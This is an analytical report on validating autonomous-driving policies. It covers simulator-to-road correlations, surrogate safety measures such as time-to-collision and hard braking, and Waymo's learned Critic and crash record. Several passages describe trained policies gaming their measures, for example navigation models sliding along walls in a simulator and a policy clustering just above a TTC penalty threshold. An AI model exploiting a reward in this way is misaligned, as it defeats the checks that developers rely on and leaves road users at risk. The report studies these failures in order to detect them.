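The gaps at intersections had a standard deviation of about 12 metres, so even with a correlation of 0.995, the typical error in predicting one real gap from its simulation is about 1.2 metres. An error of this size has little effect on an average, but it can be the difference between a near miss and a collision.

The problem is clearer with crash counts. Suppose none of the 138 road tests includes a crash, so F = 0 every time. The covariance and β are then both zero, and the formula gives a crash rate of zero with a variance of zero, even if the car crashed in 50 of the 781 extra simulations. The true crash rate could still be far too high, because 138 safe crossings are compatible with a rate of up to about 2%.

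Luo and colleagues say they may miss safety-critical problems by focusing on averages, and they leave measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work. Their road results cover gaps and lane centring during ordinary events. To extend the method to near-crashes, a developer would need dangerous events in the paired data, perhaps staged on a test track with soft targets.

A simulator can also match reality on one measure of a manoeuvre and not on another. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated and real stunt driving. Peak sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it is going, was about 85° in simulation and 87.6° in reality, but the car's peak rotation rate was 208° per second in simulation and only 40° per second in reality. The real car was slower, at 5.6 metres per second compared with 12.8, but adjusting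 for speed would lower the simulated rotation rate only to about 91° per second.

Few researchers check this broadly. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies and found that only 61 reported measures from more than one of four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

### Predicting which policy drives best

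Luo and colleagues measured correlation across events for a single policy, but a developer choosing between policies needs a correlation across policies. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested whether a policy's errors on recorded drives predict how well it drives.

The size of an error can be a poor guide to danger. KE:SAI, a research group that helps organise a driving challenge in AlpaSim, gives an example in its post *Making Progress Measurable* (2026). A car that stays in its lane but changes speed can be further from the recorded path, on average, than one that swerves off the road.

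Aich and colleagues compared 82 versions of a policy called TransFuser on 36 CARLA routes. The table shows how strongly each offline measure correlated with CARLA's driving score.

| Offline measure | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised classification error | How often the policy and the expert differ on whether to steer left, right or straight | 0.22 |
| Thresholded relative error | How often the steering error exceeds 10% of the expert's steering angle | 0.56 |
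| Uncertainty-weighted error | Errors in the policy's actions, with more weight where the policy is uncertain | 0.69 |

Earlier researchers had recommended the first two measures after testing them in simpler CARLA towns. PDMS also did worse than the uncertainty-weighted error. Aich and colleagues estimated uncertainty by running the network several times on each frame, with random parts switched off, and measuring how much its output varied. Using several separately trained networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80.

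The 82 versions had related designs, and some were the same network with 10% to 30% of its units switched off to vary its performance. A wide range of performance tends to raise a correlation, so the measure may be less useful for choosing between two good policies. The uncertainty-weighted error has adjustable weights, and if Aich and colleagues tuned them on the same versions, 0.69 is somewhat too high.

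Aich and colleagues ran their real-world tests with small remote-controlled vehicles. In short indoor tests with traffic lights and moving toys, the uncertainty-weighted error in steering and throttle had the highest correlation with every driving measure they reported. On longer outdoor routes, it was still the best predictor of success, but the unweighted error predicted the driving score better. The researchers attribute this change in ranking to the greater difference between recorded and live driving outdoors. They show the real-world correlations only in charts, without stating the values.

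A developer could therefore choose a different policy depending on the test route and on whether success or the driving score matters more. The results may also not apply to full-size cars. Aich and colleagues leave that question to future work, and Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that physical tests of scaled vehicles are not enough to show that results transfer.

### Measuring again after training

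Goodhart's law applies to these correlations too. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation models on an indoor robot and in a virtual copy of the same room. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, largely because some trained models had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls in the simulator, while the real robot stopped when it touched one.

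After Kadian and colleagues changed the simulator, including how it handled collisions, the correlation rose to 0.844. They chose the settings based on how well the simulated results agreed with the robot's, so this figure may be optimistic. Such a correlation also depends on the models tested. The original simulator would probably have looked more accurate with models that had not learned to slide.

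NVIDIA identifies AlpaSim as the simulator Luo and colleagues used in their road experiment. NVIDIA now also uses AlpaSim to evaluate its Alpamayo 1 driving model and to train policies in closed loop. The correlation of 0.995 may not hold for a policy trained in AlpaSim.

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, using 719 scenes from the AlpaSim simulator. On 433 other scenes, its average simulated score rose from 0.377 to 0.907 out of 1. The gain carried over to other simulators, which is some evidence that the model learned more than AlpaSim's quirks. The researchers did not test the adapted model on the road.

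They also had to work around AlpaSim's controller. When a plan required more braking than the car could deliver, the controller steered instead and spun the car, which happened in 32 of the 433 scenes. They avoided this by adding a layer that adjusts the plan's speed. If a real controller would not respond in the same way, the part of the higher score that came from this layer would not carry over to the road.

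*Qwen-Drive-1.0* warns against reading an AlpaSim score on its own. It reports that reinforcement learning raised the planner's score for at-fault events from 0.27 to 0.37 and cut the rate of leaving the road from 24% to 12%. In the playback tests by Zhu and colleagues, the same kind of training made the planner leave the road far more often. Paired road tests before and after training could show which simulator was closer to reality.

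The developer would have to collect new pairs with the new policy. If training has broken the link between simulated and real results, the new pairs will show a lower correlation, and the estimator will give the simulations less weight. Old pairs would not reflect the change. Suppose the simulated gaps were accurate for the old policy but are 2 metres too wide for the new one. If the developer combined old pairs with new simulations, a β of 0.85 would make the estimated gap 1.7 metres too wide.

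*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) pairs simulated and real-world results during training. For each step recorded in the real world, the method resets the simulator to the same state and repeats the action. It then uses the paired results to correct what the policy learns from simulation. This requires real-world data from the policy being trained, which is harder to collect safely with a car in traffic.

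## Near misses and hard braking as stand-ins for crashes

A few hundred paired road tests may not include a single crash, so they can't show whether a simulator predicts crashes. Road-safety researchers also had too few crashes to study, long before anyone trained a driving policy, and they began counting near misses instead. They call any measurement from ordinary traffic that stands in for crash risk a "surrogate safety measure". Many driving rewards use the same measures, so research on how well these measures track crashes applies to those rewards too.

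### Measuring a near miss

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time left until two road users collide if neither changes speed or direction. When one car follows another, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car that is 20 metres behind another and 10 m/s faster has a TTC of 2 seconds.

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving the area where two paths cross and a second one arriving there. If a cyclist leaves that area and a car enters it 1.2 seconds later, the PET is 1.2 seconds, even if the two were never on a collision course. Nobody can know the PET until the second one arrives, so a planner has to use a prediction.

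Two situations with the same TTC can differ greatly in danger. To avoid the car ahead by braking alone, a driver has to slow down at a rate of at least

(closing speed)² / (2 × gap)

With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the time to collision (TTC) is 2 seconds, and avoiding a crash takes a constant deceleration of 2.5 m/s², which is fairly ordinary braking. With a gap of 60 metres and a closing speed of 30 m/s, the TTC is also 2 seconds, but the required deceleration is 7.5 m/s², close to the limit for many cars on dry asphalt.

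TTC also ignores acceleration. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed, 10 metres apart, and the one behind starts to accelerate at 2 m/s². At that moment the TTC is infinite, but the cars will collide in about 3.2 seconds. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) proposes a measure for such cases. A reward based on TTC would not discourage a policy from starting to accelerate like this.

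These measures also ignore steering. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) notes that most safety benchmarks for automated driving use TTC, and proposes "evasive acceleration" instead, the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would prevent the collision. In the first braking example, moving 2 metres sideways within 2 seconds requires an acceleration of only about 1 m/s², so the situation is less serious if the next lane is free.

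Measurement errors also change the result. *How Good Are Deep Learning Methods for Automated Road Safety Analysis* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2023) compared time to collision (TTC) computed from real video by three tracking systems with TTC computed from hand-labelled positions. All three systems overcounted interactions and underestimated TTC, so the traffic looked more dangerous than it was. A threshold that works with a simulator's exact positions may therefore produce false alarms with a camera.

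Researchers have not agreed on thresholds for these measures. *How Much Is Too Much?* (Kalantari, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) reports that published thresholds range from about 1.5 to 4 seconds for TTC and from about 0 to 6 seconds for PET. The 0.9 seconds used in PDMS is below that TTC range. For hard braking, moving the cut-off even changes which drivers look most dangerous.

### From near misses to crashes

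Researchers often picture traffic events as a pyramid, with undisturbed driving at the bottom, near misses further up and fatal crashes at the top. If these are all stages of one process, fewer near misses should mean fewer crashes. This is plausible when a crash is a near miss that went slightly worse, for example because a driver braked half a second too late. It is less plausible when a driver falls asleep and never brakes, since near misses between alert drivers contain little information about such crashes.

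Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, uses this assumption to estimate crash risk. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) describes two versions. In block maxima, researchers divide the observation period into blocks, such as hours, and keep only the most dangerous moment of each. In peaks over threshold, they keep every moment beyond a chosen level of danger. This can make better use of the data, but the estimate then depends on the chosen level. In both versions, researchers fit a curve to the moments they kept and extend it to the point of collision.

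For block maxima, the curve is the generalised extreme value distribution. Let μ be the typical value of the smallest TTC in a block, σ its spread and z = μ/σ the distance from a typical block to a collision. The probability of a crash in a block, where the TTC reaches zero, is then

P = 1 − exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ))

The shape parameter ξ describes how quickly extreme events become rarer. When ξ is 0, the term inside the outer brackets becomes e^(−z), and when 1 + ξz is zero or less, P is 0.

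The result is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose the smallest TTC per hour at a junction has μ = 2 seconds and σ = 0.2 seconds, so z = 10. The table shows the average time between crashes for five values of ξ.

| Shape ξ | Average time between crashes |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | No crashes ever |
| −0.05 | 120 years |
| 0 | 2.5 years |
| 0.05 | 4.6 months |
| 0.10 | 6 weeks |

A hundred hours of video would do little to distinguish these cases, because the closest call in that time would typically have a time to collision (TTC) of 0.8 to 1.3 seconds under all five curves.

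Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, object that extreme value theory relies on assumptions about rare events that are hard to verify. They also say there is no consensus on how dangerous a time to collision between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds is, and that many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. The correlation between near misses and crashes varies with the setting, the threshold and the study design. They conclude that surrogate measures can reliably rank situations by severity but can't reliably estimate absolute risk.

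A ranking may be enough to choose the safer of two plans. But to decide whether saving ten seconds justifies passing a cyclist with a PET of 1 second instead of 2, a developer needs to know how much the crash risk rises.

Anis and colleagues applied the theory to 28 sites on Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, using movements recorded by automated test vehicles. Unlike most such studies, theirs included close approaches to kerbs and medians. Their model scored risky cases above safe ones 75% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they define crash risk as the probability that time to collision falls below a critical threshold, so this result doesn't show how often a crash would follow.

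### Hard braking and crash records

Hard braking is easier to record than TTC because it requires no information about other road users. In *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), Li, Shahane and colleagues from Google Research and several universities tested whether hard braking predicts crashes, using about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia. They had ten years of police records of about 1.7 million crashes on those segments, and hard-braking data from cars using Android Auto in September 2025. Segments with recorded hard braking outnumbered segments with recorded crashes by 18 to 1.

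They used negative binomial regression, a standard method for crash counts, which vary too much for simpler models. In outline, the model is

expected crashes = distance driven × exp(β₀ + β₁ × log(hard-braking rate) + other terms)

The distance driven is the total for all vehicles on the segment over the ten years. The other terms account for the type of road, the number of lanes, ramps and bends.

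The coefficient β₁ was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is the natural one, a segment with ten times as much hard braking as a similar segment has 70% more crashes per mile in Virginia but only 5% more in California. Both results are statistically significant, but with 100,000 segments in California, even a very weak association can be statistically significant.

The researchers suggest that local traffic, roads and driving habits explain the difference between the states. If so, the association may not be the same in another country, let alone for automated cars.

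The same study describes a motorway merge in the San Francisco Bay Area that had more than 80 crashes in ten years and a hard-braking rate over 70 times the average for California freeways. This example supports the measure less than it appears to, because in the study's own model for California, a rate 70 times higher raises the expected number of crashes by only 9%, while the presence of a ramp multiplies it by about 3.5. Knowing only that the segment had a ramp would have predicted much more of the danger than knowing only its hard-braking rate.

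The association also does not hold at the lowest rates of hard braking. Segments with no recorded hard braking had slightly more crashes per mile than segments with very little, which the researchers attribute to sparse traffic. On a quiet road, a month may be too short to record any hard braking.

Because the braking data cover one month and the crash data ten years, the study can detect only lasting causes, such as road layout. It shows that places with more hard braking tend to have more crashes, but a reward has to score a driver's actions at a particular moment, when the relationship can be the opposite. At a dangerous merge, the driver who brakes hard may be the one who avoids the crash. A policy trained with a large penalty for hard braking could learn to brake gently even when a pedestrian steps into the road.

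*From Lagging to Leading* cites two principles for accepting a surrogate for crashes, which co-author Feng Guo had proposed in earlier work on near-crashes. The surrogate and the crash should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. The paper, which studies hard braking, tests only the correlation.

### A measure learned from ordinary driving

A fixed time-to-collision (TTC) threshold doesn't adjust to the situation, but a gap of 3 metres is normal in a queue and extremely dangerous on a motorway. *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to learn what is normal in each situation. Its generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM) needs no crash data or danger labels.

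The network receives details of an encounter, such as the speeds, directions and sizes of the two vehicles. It predicts the distribution of gaps between vehicles in similar encounters, assuming that the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve. The more unusually small the gap is, the higher the risk.

Suppose the median gap in some situation is 20 metres and the logarithm of the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5. Then 97% of drivers keep more than 8 metres and 99.7% keep more than 5 metres, so GSSM treats a car at 5 metres as close to a collision. The same gap could be normal at walking pace.

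Jiao and colleagues tested GSSM on 110 real crashes and 2,481 real near-crashes. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision (the share of warnings that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of dangerous events that trigger a warning). GSSM scored 0.900. The next best method, at 0.842, was the Emergency Index, which estimates how hard someone would have to brake to stay clear. ACT and TTC2D, two versions of TTC that allow for sideways movement, scored 0.824 and 0.818. Time Advantage, a predicted form of PET, scored 0.700.

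GSSM's median warning came 2.60 seconds before the event, which is usually enough time to brake. TTC2D (2.83 seconds) and ACT (2.78 seconds) gave slightly earlier warnings. The Emergency Index was more accurate than GSSM for rear-end conflicts, and GSSM did poorly with pedestrians and cyclists. These exceptions don't fit well with the abstract of the journal version, *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, in which Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026) write that GSSM consistently outperforms existing measures in accuracy and timeliness.

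Even so, this is better evidence than most driving rewards have, because the events were real and GSSM was not trained on crash labels. But only 110 of the events were crashes, so the result depends mainly on near-crashes and largely shows that one kind of near miss predicts another.

A test set also contains a much higher proportion of dangerous encounters than ordinary traffic does. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is dangerous in ordinary traffic, and a measure detects 90% of the dangerous ones but also flags 1% of the safe ones. It would produce about 110 false alarms for every correct warning. A policy trained with this measure in its reward would learn to avoid many harmless situations.

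Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that GSSM ignores how severe a crash would be. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* that how common a way of driving is doesn't always indicate how safe it is. If most drivers on a motorway follow too closely, GSSM will treat tailgating there as normal.

Their alternative learns from pairs of moments. In a recording that ends in a crash or near-crash, the later moment counts as more dangerous than the earlier one. A moment from any such recording counts as more dangerous than a moment from an uneventful drive. In a third kind of pair, the researchers take a real moment and make one thing worse, such as the gap or the closing speed. The network learns to give the more dangerous moment in each pair the higher score R, using

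P(A is more dangerous than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

They trained it on 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study, in which researchers recorded 100 cars for a year in the 2000s. They then tested it on other sequences from that study and on crashes from SHRP2, a larger American study not used in training. The table gives each measure's average false-alarm rate when it has to detect at least 90% of dangerous events. The last column gives the longest average warning time each measure could provide with at least 90% of its warnings correct.

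| Measure | False alarms, 100-Car | False alarms, SHRP2 | Warning time, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC2D | 20% | 48% | 1.8 s |
| Time Advantage | 16% | 56% | 0.8 s |
| Emergency Index | 16% | 55% | 2.1 s |
| GSSM | 17% | 24% | 2.6 s |
| Learned from pairs | 3% | 14% | 6.0 s |

The three formulas did about as well as GSSM on the 100-Car crashes but much worse on the SHRP2 crashes. A developer who had checked TTC2D only on 100-Car would have wrongly expected it to do about as well as GSSM on SHRP2.

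The advantage of learning from pairs is less certain than the table suggests. GSSM and the new score had the same precision, about 94%, when each used its best single threshold for detecting at least 90% of SHRP2 crashes. The long warning times also need careful interpretation, because training treats every moment in a dangerous recording as worse than any moment in a safe one, even before anything has gone wrong. The safe 100-Car sequences contained no firm braking, which probably made them easier to recognise.

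A simpler model did nearly as well on 100-Car, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. It combines two known measures, GSSM and the Emergency Index, using weights learned from the same kinds of pairs, so it would be much easier to inspect than a neural network before anyone used it as a reward.

### The same method with simulated danger

Li, Zhong and colleagues also trained their network on conflicts from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. It is a useful comparison with Video2Reward and the other safety rewards learned in CARLA. The network receives only positions, speeds and sizes, so unrealistic images cannot explain any failure.

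When the network was trained only on simulated data, its average false-alarm rate on real events was about 80%. The researchers call this near chance, but guessing would give 95% by the same measure, so the network had learned something about danger, though far too little to be useful. In this case, the simulated events were enough to make its predictions track real danger poorly, even without any rendered frames.

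One likely reason is that every simulated car followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which always responds to the car ahead. Conflicts in the simulator arose from dense traffic and awkward road layouts. On real roads, they also arise because drivers look at their phones, misjudge gaps and fail to see motorcycles.

*Simulating the Unseen* describes how simulators usually vary conditions independently, which makes dangerous combinations much too rare. For example, a single rainstorm can cause a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility. If each occurs in one drive out of 1,000, a simulator that draws them separately will combine all three only once in a billion drives.

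Adding simulated conflicts reduced the false-alarm rate from 29% to about 17% when real data was scarce, but made almost no difference when it was plentiful. For a developer with a reward trained in CARLA, this suggests that even a modest set of real conflicts could help more than many additional simulated crashes.

The CARLA-trained model that Çakar and colleagues tested on YouTube videos did better than this might suggest, but it was scoring crashes that had already happened, which is easier.

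### When a policy trains on the measure

Researchers tested all these measures on human drivers, who weren't trying to score well on them. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), a study by the American research organisation RAND that Uber's self-driving division requested, examines what would change with automated cars. It distinguishes leading measures, such as near misses and traffic violations, from lagging measures, which count actual harm. Leading measures are valuable because the events happen often enough to give results after far fewer miles.

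The RAND researchers require a measure to be valid, reliable, feasible and hard to game ("non-manipulatable"). They also write that the link between a leading measure and harm shouldn't depend on circumstances such as speed. Human drivers who commit more violations have more crashes later, but the researchers warn that this might not hold for automated systems. That would be a case of causal Goodhart, because a policy can learn never to run a red light and still fail to detect a pedestrian.

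The study uses California's reporting rule as an example of how a measure can create bad incentives. Companies must report disengagements, which occur when a test driver takes over from the automated system. A company that wants a low figure may encourage its drivers to wait longer before intervening. The researchers also expect developers to design their vehicles to pass whatever safety test a regulator adopts.

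The relationship between time-to-collision (TTC) and crashes depends on the driver's abilities and the brakes. Consider a car moving at 10 m/s toward a stopped vehicle 15 metres away, which gives a TTC of 1.5 seconds. A person who takes a second to react has 5 metres left and would have to brake at 10 m/s², which most cars can't do. A computer that reacts in 0.2 seconds has 13 metres left and needs to brake at only about 3.8 m/s². The crash rate for human drivers at that TTC would greatly overstate the danger for the computer.

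Hard braking and time to collision can also make a drive look safe until the moment of a crash. If the car's sensors miss a pedestrian, the policy doesn't brake, so the log contains no hard braking. The car also leaves the pedestrian out of any time to collision it computes from its own detections.

Training a policy with a penalty for TTC below a threshold can also eliminate the near misses being counted while increasing crashes. Suppose human drivers in some area have 100 encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, each with a 1 in 100 chance of a crash, and another 1,000 between 1.5 and 2 seconds, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance. The expected number of crashes is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. A policy with a penalty below 1.5 seconds might eliminate the first group but have 10,000 encounters at 1.6 seconds, because driving that way saves time. If each of these still has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a crash, the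 expected number of crashes rises by two thirds, to 2.

Developers could look for this by plotting the full distribution of time to collision (TTC) before and after training. A cluster of encounters just above the threshold would be a clear warning, even if fewer fell below it than before.

Jiao and colleagues suggest using GSSM as a penalty or constraint when a vehicle plans its path. Because its score changes gradually, a policy would gain less from staying just on the safe side of a particular value than it would with a fixed threshold. But GSSM's baseline for normal driving comes from human drivers. If a developer kept retraining it on data from its own fleet, and those cars followed others closely, close following would gradually become normal and the penalty for it would shrink.

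To test a surrogate on automated cars, researchers would have to compare a fleet's near misses with its crashes, then repeat the comparison after the policy had trained on the surrogate. Neither the hard-braking study nor the tests of GSSM does this. The Miami study used data from automated test vehicles to measure the risk along a road, but did not check whether near misses predict those vehicles' own crashes. Such a check requires a fleet that has driven far enough to have a measurable crash rate, as Waymo's has.

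## Waymo's simulator, its learned critic and its crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It trains its driving policy in a simulator, using a learned model to evaluate how well the policy drives. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, enough to compare many of their crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo's crash record is therefore the best public evidence on whether a policy trained this way is safe on real roads.

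### The driver, the simulator and the critic

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three systems. The Driver is the policy. The Simulator generates traffic, along with artificial camera images and lidar scans (laser distance measurements). The Critic searches driving logs for problematic scenes and rates the driving, so it does much the same job as a reward model.

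Waymo's driving software, simulator and critic all come from one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo adapts it to each task, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce the behavior of the large versions, which are too slow to drive a car and too expensive to use for simulating and evaluating hundreds of millions of miles.

Waymo improves the Driver in two loops. In the inner loop, the Driver learns by reinforcement learning, using the Simulator and the Critic. The outer loop starts on the road:

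1. The Critic flags poor driving in the logs of driverless cars.
2. Waymo generates better behaviour for the same events and trains the Driver on it.
3. Waymo tests the new Driver in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem is gone.
4. The new version goes onto the road once it has passed the company's safety review.

The outer loop gives Waymo a steady supply of real frames and events, which a reward model trained only in CARLA never receives. But the loop relies on the Critic both to find training cases and to check new versions. If the Critic doesn't detect some kind of danger, those events never become training cases, and a new version that still has the problem may pass the check. The risk is greater because the Driver, Simulator and Critic all come from the same foundation model. If that model represented a bus's stop arm poorly, for example, the Driver might not respond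 to the arm, the Simulator might leave it out and the Critic might not flag the error.

Waymo has some protection against this. The foundation model outputs explicit objects and road features as well as internal ones, so some of the feedback can come from quantities engineers can verify. A separate software layer in the car also checks each planned path.

Waymo's description includes no figures on how well the Critic works, such as the share of dangerous events it misses or how often it agrees with human reviewers. The description also leaves out whether the Critic that verifies a fix is independent of the one used in training. The safety researcher Philip Koopman makes a similar objection to AI-generated training worlds in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026): "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo responded by pointing to its crash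 record.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo regularly updates that record on its website. The table compares its crashes through June 2026 with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The first three pairs of counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals treat the human rate as exact and the crashes as independent.

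| Type of crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

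The serious-injury figure could be slightly too low, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Even if five more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 86%.

The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, almost half of its total, where human drivers would have had 169. In most of these front-to-rear crashes, another vehicle probably ran into the Waymo car. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, whereas NAVSIM's score does not penalize most collisions from behind.

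### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding crashes on freeways. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two cars whose miles are both in the total. For injury crashes, it assumes that people don't report 32% of them to the police, which raises the human rate by about 47%. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues.

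These choices matter a great deal, and *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, makes different ones. The researchers read the descriptions of Waymo's reported incidents and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They then compared these with police-reported crashes, without correcting for unreported crashes.

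For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues use a human benchmark of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of that difference. Location probably explains most of the rest, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the busier streets its cars use. Waymo's injury-crash rate in the city is still 76% below the human rate by their figures, compared with 90% on Waymo's own page.

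Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40% less often. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, though on very few miles. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on only three crashes, with an interval from 62% lower to 269% higher.

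Teoh and colleagues also caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't make a vehicle "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo also compares its cars with a model of a fully attentive driver. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its model of an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Unlike the car's recorded speeds, the 14 mph figure can't be observed.

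Empty cars account for some of the difference in injuries. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as a pile-up behind it after it stops suddenly.

These objections don't explain a difference this large. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers do on the same kinds of city street. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, and critics such as Zipper (2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*) consider the overall question open.

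The crash record is also weak evidence about the Critic on its own, because it reflects everything that keeps the cars out of crashes, including lidar and radar, detailed maps, the software that checks each path, data from real driving and staff who help the cars remotely. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company's head of onboard software says that safe deployment takes more than better AI. The system could rarely crash even if the Critic missed some kinds of danger.

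Waymo could test the Critic more directly by checking how it scored the seconds before real crashes. It could also ask people to review a random sample of the driving the Critic had not flagged.

### How many miles it takes

A simple rule gives the number of miles needed to show that an event is rare. If an event happens independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is therefore

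λ ≤ 3/n

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in their 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. With one death, it would have to drive about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million. They concluded that developers would need other ways to demonstrate safety. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025) appears to quote the passage containing this conclusion.

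Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but its website combines deaths with serious injuries. The company says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. The national death rate also isn't an ideal comparison, because it includes rural roads and freeways.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so an average driver would have a 33% chance of covering 50 million miles without one.

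The rule also shows how hard it would be to check the Critic by sampling. If people reviewed 10,000 randomly chosen miles that the Critic had not flagged and found no dangerous driving, the true rate could still be as high as 3 dangerous events per 10,000 miles. Quartz (2026) puts Waymo's total at just over 220 million miles in March 2026, so the fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week that spring. At that mileage, the Critic could be missing up to 1,200 dangerous events a week.

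### Failing to stop for school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and other drivers have to stop. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus as children got off. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October. It reasoned that because the fleet drove about two million miles a week, it had very probably done the same thing before.

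Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars detected the buses and slowed or stopped, but then drove on too soon. Waymo had programmed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car moved.

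Waymo says the rule about priority vehicles had been in the software before without causing this behaviour. A change to one part of the system made it conflict with the rule about stopping for school buses. Tests before the release evidently didn't prevent the conflict.

Waymo did find the problem by monitoring its cars on the road, but slowly. The first known case, which Waymo identified later, happened on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, after noticing that cars were passing school buses more often, and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour. The filing doesn't mention the Critic, so it is unclear whether the Critic flagged any of these events.

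### After the software change

The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by late November and had asked Waymo to suspend service when children were travelling to and from school, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, 2025). Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Blad reports that the district's count had reached 23 by late January and that a spokesperson said violations had continued after the recall.

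At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigation agency, describes the incident, in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Testing the November software in simulation would have missed this failure unless the simulation included an assistant who gave the wrong answer.

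In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the software change had worked. The table shows the status of each official action that month.

| Action | Start | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's evaluation | 17 October 2025 | Closed in favour of the recall query |
| Waymo's recall | 10 December 2025 | Software installed, adequacy under review |
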